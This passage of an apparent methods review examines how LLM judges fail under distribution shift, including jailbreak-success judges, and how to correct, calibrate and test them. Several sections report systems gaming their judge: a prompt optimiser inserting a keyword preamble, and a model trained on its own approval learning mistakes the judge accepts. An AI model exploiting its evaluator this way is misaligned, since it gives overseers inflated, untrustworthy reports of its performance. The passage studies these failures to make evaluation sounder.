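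The study considers three kinds of distribution shift. Adversarial prompts can distort a model's outputs (attack shift), different models word their responses differently (model shift), and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others (data shift). To measure accuracy across attacks and models, the study used 2,746 responses, split equally between harmful and harmless for each combination of attack and model, so guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was only a little higher, though the paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

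Accuracy depended on the combination of judge, model and attack. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate for Gemma-27B. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For Llama's responses, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

These figures give the judges' accuracy only on responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal, and labelling them all would have cost too much, so the study sent people only the flagged responses. This removed most of the refusals that nearly any judge would classify correctly.

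Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses and StrongREJECT flags 100 of them. If another judge correctly labels 99% of the unflagged responses and 55% of the flagged ones, its overall accuracy is 94.6%. Its developers could honestly report about 95% accuracy, and the near-chance result on flagged responses would also be correct. Filtering with StrongREJECT also discarded any harmful responses it missed, so nobody can use these labels to estimate how many successful attacks the judges overlook.

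The filter makes it hard to tell how much of the judges' error comes from distribution shift. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the dataset as harmful, and similar judges may make similar mistakes. Distortion by attacks can't be the whole explanation, because direct requests contain no adversarial prompt, yet Llama's responses to them were among the hardest to judge. The near-chance result is best read as a measure of how well one judge can check another's flags. That is still important because researchers report flagged responses as successes.

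To estimate how many recorded successes are real, the study multiplies an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also rated harmful. This correction can change which attack ranks higher. For example, an attack with a 90% success rate and a precision of 0.3 would have a corrected rate of 27%, below the 35% for an attack with a 50% success rate and a precision of 0.7. In one of the study's comparisons, the best-of-N attack, which generates many responses and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, fell from the highest success rate to the lowest after the correction.

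The correction is rough because it leaves out successes that the judge missed and assumes that each recorded success rests on a single flagged response. With a precision of 0.3 and five flagged responses to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful would be 83% if the errors were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. This helps less when the responses are nearly identical, because they may all be false positives for the same reason.

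Even the precision of StrongREJECT over the whole dataset is unclear. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but swaps their percentages, giving 78% and 22%. If the counts are right, people rated only 22% of the flagged responses harmful.

### Optimising a system against its judge

In Wahi's contract-review work, a judge checked whether an agent's explanation of a defect matched a human reviewer's. Because the judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, the prompt optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not change.

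The increase from 23.1% to 80.0% was worthless as a measure of progress, but 80.0% may still be the more accurate rate. Wahi also describes this kind of judge failing a sound explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so the original rate may have been too low. Only human ratings of the explanations could settle which rate was closer to the truth. Both rates also probably come from very few cases. They would result from 3 out of 13 and 12 out of 15, and none of the suite sizes Wahi lists would produce both.

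Zhou measured the effect on a larger scale, using grade-school mathematics questions with known answers. A model with 4 billion parameters answered the questions, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on the resulting preferences. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, so the model had learned to make mistakes that the judge was more likely to accept. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between the share accepted and the share correct did not widen.

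The size of that gap depends on how often the system is wrong:

gap = (1 − a) · f − a · m

Here a is the system's accuracy, f is the judge's false-positive rate and m is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The gap cannot exceed 1 − a. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason and started at about 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only 9 points. Inflation is also not inevitable, since two of the five runs showed none when Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model.

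A panel of judges was a weak defence. Zhou combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers in one run, and 65% on average over three runs. In the 55% run, all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if the judges' errors had been independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise found types of request on which its judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

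Making the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the model's cut the false-positive rate on the trained model's wrong answers to 1%, from 72% with a prompt that only told the judge to recompute the answer. But this method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. In the programming experiment, it reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 points to 23, but increased the smaller judge's gap from 59 to 64. It also requires an answer that software can match or a judge can easily compare, which an essay or a legal opinion may not provide.

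Selection optimism in the system's prompt can inflate gains even with a perfect evaluator. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) show this with models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks with known answers. The final score exceeded accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points when the process reused 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it reused 256.

### Whether gains survive a change of judge

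Scoring the same outputs with a judge not used in the optimisation can reveal gains that depend on one judge's preferences. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on open questions from Swiss law exams. The researchers optimised prompts for four models using feedback from either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). Both judges then scored answers to 2,541 other questions. The table shows the gain over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

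| Model answering | Lenient feedback, lenient scoring | Lenient feedback, strict scoring | Strict feedback, strict scoring | Strict feedback, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Every gain carried over at least partly to the other judge. For all four models, prompts optimised with the lenient judge gained more on transfer than those optimised with the strict one. Elganayni and colleagues conclude that strict feedback overfits prompts to the strict judge, and point to narrow instructions about particular statutes in those prompts.

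The scores only partly support that explanation. Prompts overfitted to the strict judge should score well with that judge, but for three of the four models it gave higher scores to the prompts optimised with lenient feedback. The lenient judge seems to have given more useful feedback, though its leniency may not be the reason, since the judges are different models and differ in other ways. The narrow instructions could equally come from overfitting to the 60 questions that supplied the feedback.

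How much the legal reasoning improved is also uncertain. Elganayni and colleagues read answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found better analysis, but the improved answers were also all longer. Ten questions chosen for their large gains are not a fair sample, and two judges that both reward length would agree even if the reasoning had not improved.

In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that a comparison can hold when the judge changes. They trained a model to write better answers and to predict GPT-5.4's scores for them. They compared it with the untrained model and with one trained by a rival method, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rescore the outputs. Absolute scores changed a good deal. On HelpSteer2, the new method's answers scored 0.70 under GPT-5.4, 0.60 under Claude and 0.72 under Gemini.

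The three models kept the same order under both held-out judges and on all four benchmarks. The new method came first, the rival second and the untrained model last, for both answer quality and the accuracy of the predicted scores. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the work with a Llama model, the order held except for one win rate under Gemini, where the new method trailed its rival by 0.005.

The table shows how much the new method improved answer quality over the untrained model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

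| Benchmark | GPT-5.4, used in training | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| WildBench | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.016 |

If the model had learned to exploit GPT-5.4's peculiarities, its gains should have been smaller under the held-out judges. They were smaller on HelpSteer2 but larger on the other three benchmarks. Training used only 160 different examples, so the model may have had little opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues ran each condition once, so the smaller differences could also vary from run to run.

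Even when several language-model judges rank systems in the same order, the top system may not be better. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, the judges from other families would also have given the model higher scores after training, although it answered no more questions correctly. Their published error rates imply that the Llama judge's pass rate rose from about 54% to 58% and the Gemma judge's from about 81% to 93%. Zhou could detect this because every question had a known answer. Zhang and colleagues compared open-ended answers, so confirming their ordering would take human ratings, which they did not collect.

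## How combination weights, routing thresholds and error corrections go out of date

A hybrid pipeline has settings outside its individual components, including the weights for combining verdicts, the thresholds for sending outputs to a judge, and the formulas for correcting the final pass rate. Designers usually fit these settings to each component's error rate on the tuning set. If the error rates later change, the pipeline can get worse even though nobody has altered any component.

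Weighted voting shows how. Suppose three evaluators each return pass or fail, half of all outputs deserve to pass, and the evaluators make independent errors, equally often on good and bad outputs. The most accurate way to combine them is to give an evaluator with accuracy a the weight

w = log(a / (1 − a))

and take the verdict with the larger total weight. With accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The first evaluator outweighs the other two together, so the pipeline always follows it and is right 90% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right 87% of the time.

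Now suppose that on new data the first evaluator's accuracy falls to 60% while the other two stay at 70%. With the old weights, the pipeline still uses the first evaluator's verdict, so it is right 60% of the time, whereas a majority vote would be right 74% of the time. The fitted weights, which gained 3 points on the old data, now lose 14. A weight that designers set by hand, like λ in KnowU-Bench, isn't fitted to labels, but it can be just as wrong if the judge becomes less reliable.

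### Combining programs and a judge

*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) describes PAJAMA, a pipeline with many settings of this kind. It picks the better of two responses to a question, using short programs for most pairs and a judge for the rest.

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes 80 Python programs. Each scores a single response on one of ten rubrics, such as relevance or density of evidence. The prompt includes ten labelled examples from the target dataset, and a text comparison removes programs that are too similar.
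2. PAJAMA rescales each program's scores to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts the second response's score from the first's.
3. Each program votes for the higher-scoring response only if the difference exceeds that program's threshold, and otherwise abstains. PAJAMA tries thresholds from 0 to 0.14 and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy on up to 500 labelled validation pairs.
4. It drops programs with a validation accuracy below 50% and keeps the best of the rest, between 8 and 21 depending on the dataset.
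5. A statistical model estimates each program's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, and sets the voting weights accordingly.
6. If every program abstains, or the weighted vote is close to even, PAJAMA can escalate the pair to a judge.

The weights in step 5 depend on votes, not labels, so a team could refit them on unlabelled data from a new source. But if most of the programs reward long answers, they will agree with one another and receive high weights even on data where length is misleading. The team couldn't refit the thresholds or the selection this way because both require labels.

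PAJAMA's programs alone chose the preferred response in 78.1% of pairs across five datasets, close to the 79.7% for OLMo-2-13B, a judge with 13 billion parameters, and ran 47 times faster. GPT-4 labelled two of the datasets, so accuracy on those measures agreement with GPT-4. For a third, PandaLM, PAJAMA's settings were fitted to validation labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo and tested on labels from people.

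### How many cases to escalate

PAJAMA sends the least certain pairs to the judge first. The table shows its percentage accuracy as the share of pairs sent to the judge increases.

| Judge | 3.4% escalated | 32.4% | 42.1% | 71.0% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 77.4 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.9 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 78.7 |
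| Gemma-3-12B | 78.1 | 83.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 | 87.4 |

The best escalation rate depends on the judge. Accuracy peaks with OLMo-2-7B when about a third of pairs go to the judge, and with Gemma-3-12B when all of them do. With OLMo-2-1B, sending any pairs to the judge makes the pipeline less accurate than the programs alone.

Escalating a pair helps only if the judge is more accurate than the programs on pairs of that kind. Raising the escalation rate from 3.4% to 32.4% sends another 29% of the pairs to the judge. With OLMo-2-7B as the judge, this raises overall accuracy by 2.3 points, so OLMo-2-7B must be about 8 points more accurate than the programs on those pairs. On the remaining, easier pairs, it is about 7 points less accurate than the programs. Gemma-3-12B is more accurate than the programs on both groups, by about 20 points on the added pairs and 5 points on the easier ones.

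A team that tuned the threshold with OLMo-2-7B and then switched to Gemma-3-12B would get 83.9% accuracy when 87.4% was available. The opposite switch is worse. A team that sent everything to Gemma-3-12B and then moved to OLMo-2-7B would get 75.0%, which is less than the programs achieve with no judge at all. (Accuracy isn't the only consideration, since sending every pair to Gemma-3-12B cuts the speed from 27 pairs a second to 9.)

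A threshold can be wrong for new data even if the judge stays the same. The threshold applies to the programs' confidence, which comes largely from their agreement. If the programs tend to agree on wrong answers in the new data, PAJAMA will accept those answers without sending the pairs to the judge.

### What the transfer test tested

Huang and colleagues also applied the programs written for each dataset to the other four. Across the 20 combinations, accuracy averaged 1.6 points lower than with programs written for the target dataset. In 15 cases the loss was under about 2 points, and in four there was no loss or a small gain. Programs written for Preference-700K, a large mixed collection of preference data, did worst, losing 3.7 points on average and 6.9 on JudgeLM.

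However, the researchers refitted the thresholds, the accuracy filter and the selection on labelled data from each target dataset. Refitting can hide failures to transfer. If half of the 80 programs are useless on the new data, the filter removes them, and if a program's scores are more spread out there, it gets a new threshold. The test is therefore good evidence that the programs contain reusable criteria, but it does not measure how well the original pipeline would work on new data without refitting. Running the programs with their old settings on the same 20 combinations would have shown how much of the robustness came from the programs and how much from the new labels.

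Huang and colleagues conclude that a library of programs needs "only light recalibration" on a new dataset, but their recalibration used up to 500 labelled pairs, which many teams would not consider light. In a separate test, cutting the data for the voting weights to 5% changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The set of programs stayed fixed in that test, so it doesn't show that 25 labels are enough to choose the programs and their thresholds.

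### Correcting a pass rate for judge error

A judge's pass rate is biased unless its two kinds of error happen to cancel out. If we know both error rates, we can remove the bias. Let θ be the true pass rate, t the judge's true-positive rate (the share of correct answers it passes) and s its true-negative rate (the share of wrong answers it fails). The judge then passes a share p of all answers:

p = θ · t + (1 − θ) · (1 − s)

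Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + s − 1) / (t + s − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend using it for LLM judges and estimating t and s from human-labelled answers.

The error correction still works when the new system is simply better or worse than the old one. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good outputs and fails 90% of bad ones, and 80% of the new system's outputs are good. The judge passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the outputs, and the correction formula gives (0.74 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 80%, which is the true rate.

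The formula fails if the judge's error rates change. Suppose another system is also right 50% of the time but makes more convincing mistakes, so the judge's true-negative rate falls to 0.70. The judge now passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of its answers. With the old rates, the formula adjusts this to (0.60 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 62.5%, which increases the error from 10 points to 12.5.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general size of this error. If the judge's rates on the new system are t′ and s′, then with plenty of data the corrected pass rate is off by

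[θ · (t′ − t) − (1 − θ) · (s′ − s)] / (t + s − 1)

The formula's denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so it magnifies a change in the error rates most when the judge was already poor.

Correcting for a judge's errors can also magnify noise. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The judge's error rate was 2% on MovieLens, 8% on Yelp and 22% on Amazon, so one set of rates would not have worked for all three. For MovieLens, the true-negative rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

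Sometimes nobody has measured one of the rates needed for the correction. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored transaction agents in production and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. Its true-negative rate was unknown, so any corrected failure rate could only be a rough illustration. When such a judge reports no failures, the true failure rate could still have almost any value.

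### Reusing one system's error rates for another

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena. It reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But they estimated the judge's error rates from a random tenth of each model's own comparisons, so the rates were unlikely to differ much from those on the rest. The test therefore shows that the formula works when its assumption holds, but not that a team can estimate the rates on one system and reuse them for the next, which is the main way the method could save labelling. On this data, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the correction to beat a simple average of the same number of human labels.

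Fiedler tested reuse directly. Two judges read answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with the final letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler estimated each judge's error rates on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them to Gemma 3 12B. The biology results for one of the judges, Mistral Large, were dramatic:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
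| Judge's true-positive rate | 0.988 | 0.746 |
| Judge's true-negative rate | 0.395 | 0.348 |
| True accuracy | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| Judge's raw pass rate | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 57.7% | 24.4% |

Gemma was actually 5 points better than Qwen, but the corrected figures showed it as 33 points worse, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Using Gemma's own error rates avoided this false confidence, but the judge was so close to guessing on Gemma's answers that the interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0 to 100%.

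Some of the judge's apparent errors may have been fair criticism, since an answer can reach the right letter through bad reasoning. That would help explain the low true-positive rate for Gemma, but the correction would still fail because it relies on the rate being the same for both systems.

Biology was the worst of the four subjects. In four of the eight combinations of subject and judge, at least one of the two error rates differed clearly between the systems. Reuse could mislead even where the difference looked small. In mathematics, the two systems were 0.3 points apart, but the corrected comparison under Mistral Large put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

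Researchers do apply error corrections from one kind of data to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used error rates from labelled pairs to correct a judge's estimates of how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. The labelled pairs all involved AI reviews, but the study applied the same error rates to pairs of human reviewers, and called this "a plausible but untested assumption".

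One modest remedy is to report a range for the true pass rate. In the example with the observed pass rate of 60%, if the true-positive rate is 0.90 and the true-negative rate is between 0.70 and 0.90, the true pass rate is between 50% and 62.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate.

### Adding a few fresh labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need for stable error rates by using human labels from the system under test. The judge scores a large number of outputs, people label a small random sample of them, and the estimate is

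θ̂ = (judge's pass rate on all outputs) + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate, on the labelled sample)

For the system with convincing mistakes, the judge passes 60% of 10,000 outputs. If the judge passes 120 outputs in a labelled sample of 200 and people pass 100, the second term is −10 points and the estimate is 50%, which is correct. Estimates from real samples would vary around 50%.

The labels have to come from the system being scored. The next table compares the methods on the two invented systems. The old labels in it come from a system that was right 50% of the time, and both of the judge's rates on that system were 0.90.

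| Method | Better system, same judge errors (truth 80%) | More convincing mistakes (truth 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 74% | 60% |
| Rogan-Gladen, old labels | 80% | 62.5% |
| Prediction-powered, old labels | 74% | 60% |
| Prediction-powered, fresh labels | 80% | 50% |

This largely resolves an apparent conflict in the literature. Lee and colleagues say that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased under distribution shift and that prediction-powered inference does not. This is true when the shift changes only the share of correct answers, as in the first column of results. If the judge's errors change too, neither method stays unbiased with old labels.

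The labelled outputs must also be a random sample, so labels for flagged outputs alone, like those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, are unsuitable. Nor can the designer have tuned the judge on the labelled outputs. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the labelled data. If the tuning set were reused, the judge would look more accurate on it than on new outputs, and the correction would be too small.

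If these conditions hold, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improve the precision by letting the data decide how much to rely on the judge:

θ̂ = (human pass rate on the sample) + w · (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives the original method, and setting w = 0 uses only the human labels. For the judge with rates of 0.90 and 0.70, the best w is about 0.63. With that weight, 200 human labels combined with automatic scores for 10,000 outputs give roughly the precision of 320 human labels alone. This is a useful gain, but smaller than people may expect from so many automatic scores.

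Fiedler's results support using labels this way. With the same total number of labels, the PPI++ interval contained the true difference between Gemma and Qwen in seven of the eight comparisons. The Rogan-Gladen interval with reused error rates did so in two, no better than the raw pass rates. The gap is large, although the eight comparisons overlap because both judges graded the same answers.

The exception was again biology under Mistral Large, where PPI++ put Gemma 15 points ahead instead of 5. When the judge is this poor, the method falls back on the human labels, and the labelled questions seem to have favoured Gemma by chance. Fiedler advises weakening the claim then, rather than looking for an estimator that gives a more favourable result.

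### Calibrating scores task by task

Rogan-Gladen and prediction-powered inference correct an average. Score calibration changes each individual score, usually because a judge is consistently more generous or more severe than people. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, study a method called quantile matching, which replaces a judge's score j with the human score at the same position in the distribution:

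g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human score with that share at or below it. Suppose a judge gives 20% of answers a 3, 50% a 4 and 30% a 5, while people give 20% a 2, 50% a 3 and 30% a 4. The map then subtracts one point from every score. If the judge's scores already match people's on another task, applying the map there will make every score one point too low.

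Subasic and colleagues compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets, fitting each separately for every combination of dataset, attribute and judge. Quantile matching reduced the typical error on held-out items by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The median rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494, so calibration corrected the judges' scales but did not improve their ranking of the answers.

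Quantile matching can even make a useless judge look well calibrated, because it aligns the overall distributions of scores without checking whether the judge and the human gave high scores to the same answers. If a judge scored at random, the map could still bring its score distribution close to the human one.

On BiGGen Bench, which tests nine capabilities and has a different rubric for each item, every method's error was well above the average across the datasets. Subasic and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of tasks. Their explanation is plausible, because a single calibration map has to average over cases where the judge scores too high and cases where it scores too low, but it rests on one dataset. Calibration may still have reduced the error on BiGGen Bench, since the comparison was with an average that included easier datasets.

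They advise fitting a separate map for each task and attribute, and refitting it whenever the task or the judge changes. This needn't take many labels, since using all the available labels instead of a tenth of them reduced the error by only about 4%. But the held-out items always came from the same dataset and attribute as the labels, so the study measures how well a newly fitted map works, not how quickly it becomes inaccurate.

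### When the judge itself changes

Many teams access their judge model through a company's API, and the company can replace the model without notice. A drop in scores may then mean that the product has become worse or that the judge has become stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell these apart. Its monitor uses a cheap judge to score every output and a strong judge to score a sample. It combines the scores by prediction-powered inference, with the strong judge's scores in place of human labels. The monitor also keeps a set of human-labelled items, called anchors, and has the strong judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. The anchors and their labels never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the strong judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. If the gap shifts before the main alarm or soon after it, the monitor attributes the alarm to a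 change in the strong judge.

The statistical test has to allow for constant checking. Li found that a common approach, repeating an ordinary 5% significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's test keeps a running value that starts at 1 and is multiplied up or down after each anchor score. While the judge is unchanged, this value does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks it.

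When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the strong judge, the monitor detected a judge change in all 60 runs and never attributed a change to the system. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also distorted the main scores, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

Anchors can't detect the failure in the Rogan-Gladen example, where the judge stayed the same but the new system's mistakes were more convincing. The judge would score the old anchors as before, and its pass rate on the new system would still be 10 points too high. People would have to label some of the new system's outputs to discover the error.

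## How to test an evaluator on data it was not fitted to

Whether fresh labels expose an evaluator's errors depends on what is new about the labelled outputs. The designs below run from weakest to strongest.

| What the designer holds out | Claim that a good result supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | The evaluator works on more outputs from the same systems, answering the same questions | New questions, because the tuning data includes these |
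| Whole questions | It works on new questions of the same kind | New systems, whose mistakes may look different |
| Whole systems | It works on a new system similar to the old ones | New tasks and new annotators |
| Whole datasets | It works on that dataset, with its own questions, systems and annotators | Datasets that differ in other ways |

Random items are the usual choice, but they would have hidden most of the accuracy that Singh and colleagues' judges lost on unseen questions.

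Held-out systems may still answer questions that were used for tuning. A designer who wants to test an evaluator on both new systems and new questions can split the labelled outputs by system and by question. Suppose ten systems each answer 200 questions, and the designer tunes on seven systems and 140 questions, which is 980 outputs. That leaves 420 outputs from old systems on new questions, 420 from new systems on old questions, and 180 where both are new. Comparing the evaluator's performance on these three groups shows whether it has trouble with new questions, new systems or the combination. This split leaves fewer than half of the labels for tuning.

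A held-out dataset is the most demanding test, but a bad result is hard to interpret because so much changes at once, including the people who supply the labels. Narayanan (2026) isolated the effect of changing the labellers in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*. SummEval, a summarisation benchmark, contains 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated separately. The scores of one judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

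Both comparisons used the same outputs and the same judge. If the two sets of ratings had come from two datasets, the drop would have looked like a severe failure to transfer. The crowdworkers were not rating at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's scores did. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings and about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, roughly what chance would produce. That is a good reason to prefer the experts for ranking systems, although Narayanan does not claim that either panel is right. The panels also worked differently, as the experts saw one another's scores before a second round of rating.

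A designer who moves to a new dataset should have people, preferably the original annotators, relabel part of it under the original instructions. Otherwise, a difference in how the datasets were labeled can be mistaken for a failure of the evaluator.

### Resampling questions and systems

*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is less certain, because a different sample of questions would have given a different result. The same distinction applies to an evaluator, whose measured agreement also depends on which systems were in the test.

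Treating every verdict as independent makes the margin of error too small. In the grid above, the 420 outputs from old systems on new questions involve only 60 questions. If a judge misunderstands one of them, it may misjudge all seven answers. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between the judge's errors on answers to the same question, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor of

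1 + (m − 1) · ρ

For m = 7 and ρ = 0.3, this is 2.8, so the 420 verdicts carry as much information as 150 independent ones. For a judge that is 85% accurate, the 95% margin of error grows from 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where accounting for the grouping of questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error.

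The bootstrap handles this by drawing whole questions at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result many times. But drawing only questions treats the systems as fixed. To test how much this matters, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, split the systems and input texts of three datasets into halves. They used one half to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a metric's correlation with human ratings, then checked whether the interval contained the correlation in the other half.

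| What they resampled | How often the 95% interval contained the held-out correlation |
|---|---|
| Texts only | 58% to 70% |
| Systems only | 76% to 81% |
| Both | 82% to 98% |

These figures are for ranking whole systems, and the intervals from resampling both systems and texts were very wide. For ROUGE-2, a common word-overlap metric, the interval for Kendall's τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84 on a dataset with 16 systems. More texts would not have narrowed the interval much, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of systems. Resampling only three held-out systems means very little, so it is better to report all three results.

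### Test samples inside the training data

None of these designs works if the held-out material is already in the tuning data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that exploit flaws in machine-learning tasks, lists the ways this happens. For example, samples from one source can end up on both sides of a split, and a search for identical text can miss near-copies.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, checked for overlap between the training and test sets of three collections of human ratings called Polaris, Nebula and Spica. Raters used a five-level scale to judge how well a caption describes an image. Researchers use the collections to train and test metrics, and the newer collections reuse images and ratings from the older ones. The table shows how much of each test set they found in each training set.

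| Training set | Metrics trained on it | Polaris test | Nebula test | Spica test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | Polos | 0% | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Nebula | DENEB | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Spica | Pearl, Rigel | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

A test sample counted as a duplicate if the training set contained the same caption paired with a pixel-identical image. Comparing file identifiers would have missed some of the overlap. In Spica, the training and test sets share no identifiers, but 39% of the test images are also in the training set. A looser search for re-saved photographs and slightly altered captions raised the four large shares of duplicates by less than one percentage point.

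The training sets contained image-caption pairs from the test data, along with their human ratings. Of the pairs that the Polaris test set shares with the Spica training set, 96.7% had an identical average human rating in both.

The 68.4% overlap is a share of individual ratings, which Kendall's τ uses. The overlap is only 32% of distinct image-caption pairs, because the duplicated pairs are the ones that several people rated.

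Each paper that introduced one of these metrics tested it on sets that hardly overlap with its training data. Overlap becomes a problem when later papers reuse a metric as a baseline. Three of them report results for Polos on the Nebula test set, about a quarter of which is in Polos's training data.

### How much the duplicates were worth

Zhang and colleagues retrained Pearl without the 13.7% of its training samples that also appeared in an evaluation set. On the Polaris test set, its score fell from 61.32 to 57.61 (Kendall's τ multiplied by 100, averaged over three training runs). The drop by itself doesn't prove that Pearl had memorised anything, because training on less data may also lower the score.

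To separate the two explanations, they compared the models on different parts of the same test set. A general loss of quality should lower the score on every part, while a loss of memorised answers should affect only the duplicated samples. The effect specific to duplicates is therefore

I = (gain on duplicated samples) − (gain on samples with unseen images)

where each gain is the score of the model trained on the full data minus the score of the one trained without duplicates. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. For Pearl, it came to 5.24 points.

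They also trained a control model with as many training samples removed as in the deduplicated version. The removed samples had similar numbers of ratings and similar scores, but none of them occurred in a test set. If having less training data had caused the deduplicated model's poor results, the control should have done as badly.

| Comparison with the deduplicated model | Gain on duplicated samples | Gain on unseen images | Specific to duplicates (95% interval) |
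|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl, full training set | 6.45 | 1.20 | 5.24 (4.08 to 6.42) |
| Pearl, matched control | 7.37 | 0.18 | 7.19 (6.09 to 8.31) |
| DENEB, full training set | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.33 (−0.10 to 0.76) |

The control kept the whole advantage on duplicated samples and had almost none on unseen images, so the amount of data did not cause the advantage. DENEB's training set contained half of the Polaris test set, but the effect specific to duplicates was too small to distinguish from zero.

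The strongest evidence of memorisation is how Pearl's advantage grew during training. The next table gives the score on the duplicated samples after each epoch (one pass over the training data), averaged over the runs that reached that epoch.

| Epoch | Trained with the duplicates | Trained without them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 34.1 | 28.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 28.9 | 7.3 |
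| 4 | 38.0 | 28.3 | 9.7 |
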